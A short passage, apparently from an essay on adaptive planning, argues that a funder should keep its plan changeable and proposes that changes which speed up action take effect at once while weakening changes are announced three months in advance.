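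A funder shouldn't make its plan impossible to change, since it may have chosen the wrong signpost. Haasnoot and colleagues provide for a full reassessment when the assumptions behind a plan are clearly no longer true. As a compromise, the funder could let changes that make it act sooner take effect immediately, but publish any change that weakens a commitment three months before it takes effect. If the signpost appears during those three months, the original commitment still applies.
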